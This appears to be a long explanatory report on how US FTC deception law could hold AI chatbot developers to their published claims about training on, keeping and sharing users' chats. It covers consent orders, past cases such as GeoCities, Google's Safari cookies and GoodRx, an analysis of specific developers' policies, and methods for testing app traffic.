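# Holding AI developers to their data-use claims under the law on deceptive privacy policies

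## The ban on deceptive claims and how a consent order works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices false advertising and other dishonest dealing with consumers. Since 1998 it has used that general power against companies whose privacy policies were untrue. A company that promises not to share its customers' data and then shares it has misled them, much as a shop does when it misstates a price. Developers of AI chatbots now publish similar promises about whether they train models on users' conversations, how long they keep those conversations and who reads them. A data-use claim is a published statement about what a company collects, trains on, shares, keeps or deletes, and the existing law on deception applies to it.

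Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress passed the Act in 1914 with a ban on unfair methods of competition. It added the words about deception in 1938 so that the FTC no longer had to prove harm to competition. Congress did not define "deceptive", and the FTC wrote the working definition.

### What makes a claim deceptive

In its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew three elements of deception from decades of decided cases. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material. Two commissioners dissented, but the test is still in use. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, applied it in January 2026 against Corpay, a seller of fuel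 cards.

A representation can be express or implied. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC considers the net impression left by the whole document. Omitting a qualification that people need in order not to be misled can also be deceptive. Suppose a developer offers a training opt-out, a setting that lets users tell it not to train on their data, but still trains on any chat that a user has rated with a thumbs-up. The developer does offer the setting, but failing to disclose the exception could make that offer deceptive.

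A claim isn't deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it unreasonably. The FTC illustrates this with an older ruling's example of the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable people, not a majority, and if a statement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print often fails to help. Corpay advertised per-gallon discounts but withdrew much of the saving in disclaimers so small that its own employees read them in a specially enlarged version. The Eleventh Circuit held that such disclaimers could not save the advertisements. A developer may face a similar risk if it puts a friendly one-line summary on its settings page and the exceptions deep in a long policy.

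A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do with regard to a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though a company may rebut this with evidence. Once the agency has shown materiality, it does not have to prove injury separately. It treats the two as the same thing, because people who would have chosen differently have been harmed.

It is now less certain how far this presumption supports a privacy case. Christopher Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" of a product, unlike price, and said that when it is secondary, claims about it may be less likely to be material. Mufarrige directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which brings these cases, but he was giving personal views and acknowledged that some companies sell privacy as a core feature. But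 the 1983 test covers conduct as well as purchases, and a promise not to train on chats may well affect what someone is willing to type into a chatbot, even if it played no part in their choice of chatbot.

None of the three elements concerns the company's intent. The Eleventh Circuit stated that a practice can be deceptive without proof of intent, and even if nobody was actually deceived. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, contrasted this with ordinary fraud, where the victim must show a knowing or careless falsehood and a resulting loss. The difference makes sense because Section 5's main remedy is an order to stop, and a mistake misleads people as much as a lie does. So if a faulty filter lets opted-out chats into a training run, the developer's promise is false whether or not anyone there knew. Knowledge still helps the FTC's case, because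 the FTC presumes that a false claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false.

### Unfairness

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which the FTC can prove without showing that a company made a false statement. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Corpay lost on this ground too, because it billed customers for extras they had never agreed to and could barely find on their statements.

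Unfairness matters most for data when a company changes its terms after collecting it, because customers who have already handed over their data can hardly avoid the new terms. FTC staff warned in a blog post that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its privacy policy. They cited the agency's case against Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", which had rewritten its policy without telling anyone so that it could share customer data.

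Unfairness is harder to prove than deception. The FTC would have to identify the substantial injury a person suffers when a chat becomes one of millions of training examples, then weigh that injury against the benefits of a better product. A deception case is easier to bring when a developer has made a definite claim and broken it.

### From investigation to order

A consumer's letter, a question from Congress or a news article can set off an investigation, which the FTC normally keeps private. Its staff can use a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers or testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce it. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they may issue a complaint.

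Most privacy cases have settled at this point. As the FTC (2025) describes the procedure, the company signs a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability but accepts an order and gives up its right to appeal. The commissioners then vote on whether to accept the agreement provisionally. If they do, they publish it for comment, usually for 30 days, and then decide whether to make the order final. The final order, called a consent order, typically runs for many years. In privacy cases, it often requires the company to hire an assessor, an outside firm that reports periodically on the company's compliance.

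A first false claim usually carries no fine under Section 5, but a company that breaches a final order is liable for a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC must seek the penalty in a federal district court. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the maximum at $53,088 per violation.

The FTC can set aside a consent order even after it becomes final. In December 2025 it reopened and set aside an order it had imposed the year before on Rytr, an AI writing service. Mufarrige presented the reversal as a way to reassure the AI industry.

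A company that refuses to settle has traditionally faced a trial before an FTC administrative law judge, with appeals first to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. That process has been in doubt since March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an FTC order over Intuit's advertisements for "free" tax software. The court held that deceptive-advertising claims resemble common-law actions for fraud and deceit so closely that a federal court must decide them. The ruling also matters to companies based outside those three states, because a company may appeal an FTC order wherever it does business, and any large AI developer has customers in Texas.

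Consent orders probably survive the Intuit ruling. According to the opinion, earlier rulings that let agencies decide disputes depended on consent, and Intuit had never consented. But the ruling changes the bargaining, because the alternative to settling is now a lawsuit in federal court.

The FTC has also long been able to sue in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act and ask for an injunction. When such a case settles, the two sides agree on the text of an order and submit it to the judge, who signs it. Lawyers call this a stipulated order. It may impose the same bans and reporting duties as an administrative consent order, but it is enforced differently. The FTC issues a consent order itself and can reopen it, as it did with Rytr, but has to go to court for penalties if the company breaks it. Because a stipulated order is the court's own, only the judge can change it, and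 a company that disobeys risks being held in contempt. In January 2026 the FTC asked a court to hold a group of payment processors in contempt over a 2015 order.

### GeoCities

The FTC's first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, shows the whole administrative process. GeoCities hosted free personal home pages and had more than 1.8 million members. Its membership form required information such as name, e-mail address and date of birth, and included optional questions about income, education, marital status, occupation and interests.

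The FTC's complaint, printed in *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), compares the company's statements with its alleged conduct. GeoCities had written of the optional answers, "We will not share this information with anyone without your permission". In a September 1997 newsletter apologizing for confusion over some marketing e-mails, it repeated that it would "NEVER" give out personal information without permission. According to the FTC, it had sold, rented or otherwise disclosed members' information, including children's, to outsiders who used it to target advertising. The FTC also charged that GeoCities had given the impression that it collected and kept the details of entrants to a children's club and contests itself, when third parties ran these activities and held the data.

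The legal argument consists of little more than a quoted statement, the meaning a reader would take from it, and a practice that contradicts it. There was also evidence of the breach outside the company, because members had received unsolicited advertising e-mails matched to the neighborhood they had chosen.

The FTC announced the settlement in August 1998 and allowed 60 days for comment. GeoCities admitted nothing. The FTC's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998) explains the terms, which required much more than truthful claims. GeoCities had to post a notice saying what it collected, why, who would receive it, and how members could see their data or have them removed. It had to offer existing members deletion, and delete children's information unless a parent agreed to its being kept. It also had to ask outsiders who already held the data to delete them, and stop doing business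 with any that refused. However, GeoCities could keep some information in an archive for back-ups and a few other purposes if its privacy notice disclosed this.

The FTC made the order final in early 1999 by a vote of 4–0, after adding a provision to fit a new law on children's privacy. The order was to last twenty years. Each breach could have cost the company $11,000, the maximum at the time.

### From a chat to a trained model

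The GeoCities remedy applied to records. The company could find a member's entry in its database, delete it, and ask advertisers to do the same. A chatbot developer also keeps records, but it may use them to train a model, and the remedy is harder to apply to a model.

When a user sends a message, it goes to the developer's servers, where the model produces a reply. The developer usually stores both in a database under the user's account so that the user can reopen the conversation later. There may be more copies in backups and in the logs that engineers use to trace faults. Software may scan the chat for signs of abuse, and employees or contractors read some chats to check flagged material or grade the answers.

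If the developer trains on chats, it next selects the ones it considers eligible, and it should exclude those of users who have opted out. It may also remove names and other identifying details. It then copies what is left into a training set, a large collection of text prepared for training. The new copy is often in a different system from the original and no longer filed under the user's name.

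Training then changes the model itself. A language model is a very long list of numbers, often many billions, that determine how it responds to text. The training software runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each chat shifts a great many numbers slightly, and those shifts mix with the shifts from everything else. The file has no one place that holds a particular chat, though a model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that appeared often in the training data.

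Deleting a chat does not change a model already trained on it, because the finished model does not retrieve text from the database or the training set when it answers. Similarly, if a teacher writes the class average on the board and then shreds one pupil's paper, the average on the board stays the same.

The effect of a deletion therefore depends on its timing. If the user deletes a chat before the developer copies it into a training set, the chat need never reach a model. If the user deletes it after it has been copied but before training, the developer must also find and remove the second copy. Once training is over, the reliable fix is to retrain from a point before the chat was used, which can be very expensive for a large model. Researchers have devised cheaper methods for removing the influence of chosen examples, but it is hard to confirm that none remains.

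## Turning a developer's data policy into claims that can be tested

A privacy policy contains both promises and permissions, and only the promises can turn out to be false. Anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to its policy therefore has to separate the two first. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, includes a typical sentence in the policy that took effect in July 2026: the company "may use your Inputs and Outputs" to train and improve its models, unless the user opts out in the account settings. Inputs are what a user types or uploads, and outputs are Claude's replies. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has published the wording beside the version it replaced.

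The first half of that sentence says only that Anthropic may train on chats, so it is true whether Anthropic trains on all of them or none. The exception for people who opt out implies a promise that Anthropic won't train on their chats. That promise could be false, but it is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which chats and which training it covers.

Other passages supply the missing details. Anthropic explains in *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* that turning training off covers new chats and keeps stored chats out of future training runs, but doesn't remove them from training that has already started. The policy has two exceptions, for conversations flagged for safety review and for those a user has reported, for example through the feedback buttons. With these details added, the claim could be refuted by showing that Anthropic started a training run after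 a user opted out, and that the training set contained even one of that user's chats that nobody had flagged or reported.

Express promises are the easiest to turn into testable claims. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states, "Once you opt out, new conversations will not be used to train our models." Implied promises depend on what a reasonable reader would take from the text as a whole. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log of changes for users, told them in 2026 that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models". A reader could easily conclude that the setting stops all such use, but the two exceptions, which appear in the full policy and not in the summary, still allow some.

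The summary is therefore also an example of a possible omission. Anthropic could answer that it urged users, on the same page, to read the full policy. The FTC could reply that a chat flagged for safety review may well be one the user would least want reused, so the exception matters to people even if it affects few chats.

Statements that a developer "may" do something are the hardest to test. A developer that says it "may" review chats has made no promise about whether it will. The word could still mislead if the developer reviewed every chat and readers took "may" to mean occasionally, but someone would have to show that readers understood it that way. Vague verbs are almost as hard to test. OpenAI writes that it takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets", which would be false only if it took no steps, or trivial ones.

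### What researchers found in the policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. Some of those documents were too general, so they also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from the sign-up screens, the chat window and the settings, which gave them 28 documents in all. They labeled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work. They didn't use language models because they feared errors.

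The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside the chatbot, which said that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". They listed Amazon as "not specified" in their comparison.

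They also read "may" as "does", so if a company reserves the right to train on chats and never disclaims it, they assume that it trains. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't help in a deception case, because a company that wrote "may" and then trained has done what it said it might do.

Retention caused similar trouble. King and colleagues write in one place that every developer seems to keep some chats indefinitely, but in another they list only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Both statements are probably right, because the first counts chats held for safety investigations or quality checks and the second concerns chats more generally. Still, two careful readings of the same documents gave different answers about whether a developer keeps chats forever, so a tester would have to decide which chats the question covers before looking for evidence.

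Their most useful finding for enforcement is that nearly every company's main policy omits data practices described in secondary documents. For OpenAI, they had to read six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. Most companies e-mail their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

Before alleging an omission, a tester needs to read all the pages where the developer describes its data use, and there may be many. For example, OpenAI's main policy and its page on training don't explain whether the company trains on a chat that an opted-out user has rated. That isn't yet evidence of an omission, since the answer may be on another page.

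Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied how the wording of these policies changes over time. They gathered 74 past versions of privacy policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, and 115 supplementary documents. These came from 11 developers in five countries and ran up to August 2025. They left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. Software then compared each version with the one before it, sentence by sentence. An old sentence counted as modified if it had a close match in the new version and as deleted if it didn't. Unmatched sentences in the new version counted as added. They then sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by topic.

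The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 50% longer than general software policies in 2019. In 2025, around 75% of their sentences contained at least one word from a list of vague terms such as "might" and "sometimes". This measure is crude because it also counts careful sentences that explain when an exception might apply. An earlier study found a similar share, 72%, in ordinary software policies in 2021.

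Small edits can change what a developer has claimed. OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, which turned a permission into a statement of fact, and later put the word back. Mistral, a French developer, once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter out personal data and later changed this to "good practices". ConductAtlas's comparison shows that Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it "will" store the whole conversation when a user rates a reply, but by July wrote that it "may". A tester who quotes the wrong version could accuse a company of breaking a promise it had already withdrawn or had not yet made.

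Tao and colleagues also matched the edits to outside events. Companies tended to change their wording as soon as they launched new products. When Mistral launched its products in December 2023, it replaced a statement that it did not collect private or customer data with a description of the data it collected. Edits that followed regulators' actions took longer. OpenAI expanded its explanation of model training about a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over its Grok chatbot. The researchers describe these matches as correlations and don't claim causation.

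### What four developers now promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on consumers' chats, and all offer a way to refuse. OpenAI's terms are in its *US privacy policy* of May 2026. The company revised the policy in September, but according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a machine-written summary, it may still train on users' content unless they opt out. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and the consumer policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude content the companies process for business customers.

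The opt-outs cover different chats. OpenAI's covers "new conversations" but doesn't specify what happens to those the company already holds. Anthropic's also excludes stored chats from future training runs. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in October 2026, Google does not use a person's future chats to improve its AI models if the "Keep activity" setting is off and the person sends no feedback.

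But Google adds an exception: "Your Gemini settings don't control processing of your chats to create anonymised data". Google may use this data to improve its services. If a tester found traces of an opted-out chat in Gemini, Google could reply that it had anonymized the chat first. The dispute would then be about whether Google had anonymized it well enough.

All three companies also have a private mode (Temporary Chat at OpenAI, Incognito at Anthropic and temporary chats at Google) and promise not to train on what people type there. These promises are among the plainest in the documents and are good candidates for a test.

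Meta promised less in the documents that King and colleagues read in 2025. It said that it could train on chats with its assistant, and it gave no clear way to opt out. It also said that it could use posts, photos and captions from its other services, but not private messages. Meta may have changed its terms since. A developer that offers no opt-out can't deceive users by failing to honor one, so the law on deception may be hardest to enforce against the company that gives users the least control. Meta's exclusion of private messages is the part of its statement that evidence could prove false.

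Submitting feedback can undo much of an opt-out. If a Gemini user with Keep activity off submits feedback, Google collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploads and material from connected apps, and may use them to develop its AI. People who press a thumbs-down button probably don't expect to share a day of conversation. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. Anthropic stores the entire conversation that a user has rated and keeps feedback for five years.

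Retention promises also have exceptions. OpenAI says it will remove a deleted chat within 30 days unless it needs the chat for security, safety or legal reasons. A court order that had made it keep consumer chats stopped applying in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If a user allows training, OpenAI also need not remove a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also sets a 30-day limit for deletion from its back-end storage. Meta wrote that it keeps information for "as long as we need it", which gives no time limit to test.

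Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit. With Keep activity off, it retains chats "with your account for 72 hours". This wording allows Google to keep a copy that is detached from the account. Elsewhere in the same document, Google says that human reviewers may still look at these chats to protect users and the public, and that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. A person who read only the answer about 72 hours might reasonably think that Google deletes all of these chats after that time.

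Google states that it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside human reviewers. Anthropic promises in its *Claude data privacy FAQ* to remove the link to the user's ID before any review and to limit access to a small number of people involved in model training. The chat itself may still identify the user, because people type their own names. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 policies also mentioned human review for training. OpenAI's 2026 policy lets it monitor any content to prevent misuse.

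King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. But King's team had found no commitment by Meta to de-identify chats before training, so it isn't clear that the workers' account contradicts anything Meta promised. If a reviewer at Anthropic reported seeing chats with e-mail addresses attached, that would contradict an express promise by the company.

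The table takes seven of these promises and sets out what would break each one, and who could find out.

| Statement | What would make it false | Where the evidence would lie | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: after an opt-out, it does not train on new conversations | A conversation begun after the opt-out enters a training set | History of the user's settings, records of which chats the company selected, the training set | OpenAI; outsiders can only look for traces in the model's answers |
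| OpenAI: it removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions | A copy survives past day 30 and no exception applies | Databases, backups, deletion logs | OpenAI; the user sees only that the chat has left the history |
| Anthropic: after an opt-out, it leaves stored chats out of future training runs | A run that starts later includes an old chat that nobody flagged or reported | Start date of the run, the training set, safety flags | Anthropic |
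| Anthropic: it removes the link to the user's ID before any review | A reviewer opens a chat with the user's e-mail address attached | Review software, access logs, reviewers' testimony | Anthropic and its reviewers |
| Google: with Keep activity off and no feedback, it does not use future chats to improve its AI models | Google trains on such a chat without anonymizing it | The training set, records of the anonymizing process | Google |
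| Google: it does not use Gemini chats to show ads | Google picks an ad because of something in a chat | Ad-selection logs, the ads themselves | Google has the logs; any user can see the ads |
| Meta, as King and colleagues reported in 2025: it does not train on private messages | A private message enters a training set | Records of what Meta copied from its messaging services | Meta |

For most rows, the deciding evidence is inside the company. Some of it should be easy to find there. OpenAI, for instance, says it keeps a record of each deletion request so that it can verify that it complied, and an investigator could compare those records with the data still in storage.

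### Which version of a policy applies

By October 2026 ConductAtlas had captured 20 versions of OpenAI's US policy. It stores a digital fingerprint of each version, which would let anyone check later that the copy is unaltered. A case over a chat has to start from the version that governed it, which isn't always the version in force when the developer trained on the chat.

In an early 2024 post on quiet changes of terms, FTC staff wrote that a company that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting ...". On this view, the promise in force when data was collected continues to apply to that data, so a developer that collected a chat in July under a promise not to train on it can't rewrite its policy in October and then train on that chat.

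They relied on the 2004 Gateway Learning case and a 2023 case against 1Health, a genetic testing company. The FTC alleged that 1Health had changed its policy so that it could share personal data with more kinds of third parties, and had applied the change to people who had already provided their data. In both cases, the FTC alleged that the company had not notified the people affected or obtained their consent.

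Because both notice and consent were missing, the cases don't settle whether clear notice alone would have been enough. The post condemns "surreptitious" changes, which suggests that the secrecy is the problem, but its use of "unilaterally" suggests that users must agree. The staff also argued that people may find it hard to leave a service once its privacy promises have drawn them in, which is a reason to require consent.

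The post was still on the FTC's website in May 2026. It is some evidence of how the staff read the law, but it does not bind the commissioners or a court, and its account of the two cases describes the FTC's allegations, not a judge's findings.

To find which version of a policy applies to a chat, a tester needs the chat's date, the user's country and the product, since OpenAI has a separate policy for Europe and business customers have their own contracts. A policy can also take effect later than it is published. Anthropic published its July 2026 policy on June 8, a month before it took effect. The date a user accepted the new terms can also matter, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 change.

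### Anthropic's move from opt-in to opt-out

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only in limited cases. An earlier version of its policy stated, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models", with exceptions that included chats flagged for safety review and, as King and colleagues quote the policy, cases where users had "explicitly opted in". In late August 2025 the company announced that it would train on the chats of people using its Free, Pro and Max plans unless they switched the setting off. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks online terms. Anthropic would also keep users' chats for five years if they allowed training.

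Existing users saw a notice in the product. They originally had until September 28 to choose, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic later moved the deadline to October 8, after which users had to choose to keep using Claude. The new terms took effect immediately for anyone who accepted early and covered only new or resumed chats, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). So for several weeks, two people could type the same message on the same day under different promises. To establish which promise applied, an investigator would need Anthropic's record of when each person accepted the new terms.

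The design of the notice drew criticism. According to a news report carried by TechYes, the notice was headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" and had a large black "Accept" button at the bottom. The line about training was in smaller print, beside a switch already set to "On". Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that training was also on by default when new users signed up.

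Most of this change looks lawful when measured against Gateway Learning and 1Health. Anthropic announced it publicly, showed existing users a notice and did not apply the change to their dormant chats.

Anthropic's policy change is most open to challenge over resumed chats. Anthropic writes that the data it may use for training include "the entire related conversation". Someone who confided in Claude in the spring, under the old promise, and added one line to the same chat in November could have made the spring messages available for training. Anthropic disclosed that the change covered resumed chats, but a user could easily continue an old one without realizing that this affected the earlier messages. Those messages are the sort of data that the FTC's staff said a company can't reclaim unilaterally.

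The choice screen raises a separate problem. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic told users that it might use their chats "if you choose to allow us to". A person who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch did not choose in any ordinary sense. The FTC could argue that the screen, with its heading about updated terms and its large button, gave a significant minority of reasonable people the net impression that they were agreeing to routine legal changes. It could also argue that the subject was material, because Anthropic had previously made a point of not training on chats without permission.

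Anthropic would have good answers. The switch was on the same screen as the button, with a plain sentence next to it, whereas Corpay put its disclaimers in tiny print. Users could change their minds at any time, and people may leave a default alone because they don't mind it.

The evidence on what users understand doesn't settle this. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational AI in which only 7% had opted out of training and many misunderstood what opting out does, but the survey didn't test Anthropic's screen. A much better test would show the actual screen to a sample of users and then ask them what they had agreed to. Anthropic's records would also help, especially those showing how long people spent on the screen and how many later found the setting and turned it off.

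An unfairness case would be harder because most users could have avoided any injury by changing a setting. The FTC's best reply would be that people who didn't notice the setting had no reason to look for it, and that they could only partly undo the mistake. Someone who discovered the setting in December could keep their chats out of later training runs, but couldn't remove them from any model that Anthropic had already trained on them.

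The theory that the choice screen deceived users seems the strongest of these, but it is unproven without evidence of what users understood. The retroactivity theory is strong only for the old messages in resumed chats, and someone would still have to show that Anthropic trained on them.

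## Checking from outside whether data are shared

Outsiders can check promises about sharing more easily than promises about training. A website or app often sends data to other companies directly from the user's browser or phone, so the device's owner can record what leaves it, a method researchers call traffic analysis.

### How a tester records the traffic

The tester first saves dated copies of the policy and of any assurances on the sign-up screens. They then open an account with invented details and record the session as they use the product as a customer would, signing in, chatting and changing the privacy settings. It helps to type in a canary, a phrase that wouldn't occur by chance, and search the recording for it afterwards.

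A tester can see what a web page sends by using the browser's built-in developer tools, which list each request with its destination address, attached cookies and content. For a phone app, the tester usually needs a proxy, a program that sits between the phone and the internet and copies what passes through. Because apps encrypt their traffic, the proxy has to pose as the server. It presents its own security certificate, which the tester has set the phone to trust, then decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the real server.

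Many developers prevent this by "pinning", which means building the app to accept only one particular certificate. The tester can sometimes modify the app to remove the check. If that fails, they can still record the names of the servers the app contacts, but not what it sends them.

The tester next finds out who owns each server. An address at facebook.com is obvious, and others can be looked up in public lists of known trackers. A tracker is another company's code, embedded in a site or app, that reports on what people do there. The tester then compares the recipients, and the data each received, with what the policy says. Repeating the session with a privacy setting switched off, or in a different browser, shows whether that changes what is shared.

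### Google and Safari

The best-known case built on this kind of evidence concerned cookies. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a browser and gets back on later visits. An advertising company with ads on many sites can use a cookie to recognize the same browser across them. Apple's Safari browser blocked cookies from such outside companies by default.

Google ran the DoubleClick advertising network and offered a plug-in for opting out of its tracking cookie, but had no version for Safari. It told Safari users that they didn't need one if they had left the browser's settings alone, because this "effectively accomplishes the same thing as setting the opt-out cookie". Consumer Watchdog (2012), a campaign group, quoted the advice in a letter to the FTC's chairman.

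In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, published evidence that the advice was wrong. His blog post *Safari Trackers* (Web Policy, 2012) traces, request by request, how Google's cookie got past Safari's block. Safari made an exception to the block when a user submitted a form to an outside company, for example to enter an address. Some Google ads contained an invisible frame, and for Safari users, Google's server filled the frame with an empty form and a script that submitted it. Safari then accepted a cookie from DoubleClick as if the user had filled in the form.

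That cookie was short-lived. Mayer (2012), in *Setting the Record Straight on Google's Safari Tracking*, explained that Google was using account information to personalize ads on other companies' sites. But once Safari held any cookie from doubleclick.net, it accepted others from the same address, which could include the ordinary tracking cookie that Google had told these users was blocked.

Mayer sent Google's server 400 browser identification strings to confirm that it treated Safari as a special case. He looked for the underlying mechanism on the home pages of 500 popular American websites and found it on 39. He also browsed the New York Times in a fresh copy of Safari and then opened Google's page of advertising preferences, which now listed inferred interests. This showed that Google was using the cookie to build a profile, which he could not have proved from the traffic alone. KQED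 reported that in another test, ads on 22 of the top 100 websites installed the tracking code on a computer, and ads on 23 installed it on an iPhone.

According to Consumer Watchdog, Google removed the advice about Safari after learning of the research, but the group had a screenshot from February 14. This is a good reason to save a company's claim before contacting the company.

In August 2012 the FTC (2012) announced a settlement with Google. The agency charged that Google had placed the tracking cookies for several months in 2011 and 2012, despite what it had told Safari users. Since October 2011, an FTC order over Google's social network Buzz had barred the company from misrepresenting how far people could control the collection of their information. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breach of an order, and to disable the cookies.

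Google denied liability, and Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented for that reason. The other four commissioners replied in an FTC statement that the important question was whether Google would obey in future.

The case was unusually easy to prove because Google had made a specific statement about one browser, and anyone with that browser could show it was false. Deception doesn't require intent, so it hardly mattered whether Google had meant to place the tracking cookie as well as the short-lived one. But without the Buzz order, the same evidence would probably not have led to a fine.

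### GoodRx

GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs and online medical appointments. It promised never to give users' "personal or health information" to advertisers or any other outside company, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information*. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, exposed GoodRx's sharing of users' information in February 2020. Three years later the FTC charged that GoodRx had disclosed users' health information to Facebook, Google and other companies, and had used Facebook's advertising system to target its own users with ads based on their health. A recording of the data sent from a user's phone could reveal the disclosures, but not how GoodRx chose which users to target.

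GoodRx agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and a ban on sharing health data for advertising. It also had to tell the recipients to delete the data, according to Axios' *GoodRx fined $1.5M for sharing health data with Facebook and Google* (2023). The company said it had settled to avoid the time and expense of litigation.

The penalty was for GoodRx's alleged violation of the Health Breach Notification Rule, not for its broken promise. The FTC, which had never enforced the rule before, alleged that GoodRx had failed to tell people about the unauthorized disclosures.

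### Mental health apps

People now tell chatbots much of what they told GoodRx. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, each with at least 10,000 downloads. Ten were AI companions or chatbots. Five of the 25 needed an access code from an employer, clinic or other organization, so the researchers could fully use only 20. They ran these 20 on a Samsung phone in the summer of 2026 and decrypted the traffic of eight. For the other twelve, they could record only which servers the apps contacted.

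They also searched the code of all 25 apps for 432 known trackers, though an app may not use every tracker it contains. They found 127 trackers across the apps, many of them repeats, and the privacy policies named only 19. All but one app contained at least one tracker that its policy didn't name. When the researchers ran the 20 accessible apps, every one contacted a tracker's servers, and 14 contacted a service used for advertising or measuring ads. Talkie, a companion app, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them.

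The team used two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to read the policies, and checked their answers against labels that two of the researchers had made by hand. The models got 7 of 240 labels wrong. King and colleagues had avoided language models in their own study for fear of errors, but that fear now looks excessive for simple yes-or-no questions. Manual review was still useful because it removed seven false alarms about phone permissions, where a policy had disclosed the practice indirectly.

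The 24 developers did not necessarily deceive their users, because the researchers counted a tracker as undisclosed if the policy didn't name it, even if the policy mentioned "analytics services". They based this standard on European rules on naming recipients. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that leaving out the name was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them, and the name of a crash-reporting service might not matter to them.

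Aura, a wellness app, looks more exposed to a deception claim. It told new users that their answers were "private and will not be shared", yet its policy named only one of the app's 11 trackers, and the app contacted Facebook and Google's advertising network. The study reports which companies the apps contacted but not what each tracker received. If Facebook learned only that someone had opened the app, Aura may have kept its promise about the answers. But using a mental health app is revealing in itself, and an advertising identifier shared by all the apps on a phone can link that use to the person's other activity. In a similar case brought by the FTC, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million over sharing users' data with Facebook and others after promising users confidentiality.

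The clearest finding about AI concerns Rocky, a coaching chatbot. To read its replies aloud, the app sent the text of each one from the phone to an Amazon speech service. A coach's replies can easily reveal what the user has said, but Rocky's policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

Three developers had answered the researchers by November 19. Hapday agreed that its policy should have named the services and rewrote it to list them, along with its AI providers. Limbic explained that its app's permission to use the microphone came from another company's customer-support software and was never used, which suggests that developers don't always know what is in their own apps.

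### Checking an agent against its policy

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, is harder to check than an ordinary app. An ordinary app sends data to companies its developer chose in advance, but an agent may choose a recipient while it works, for example by passing details from a user's files to a booking service. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that runs beside an agent on the user's computer and checks its use of data as it happens.

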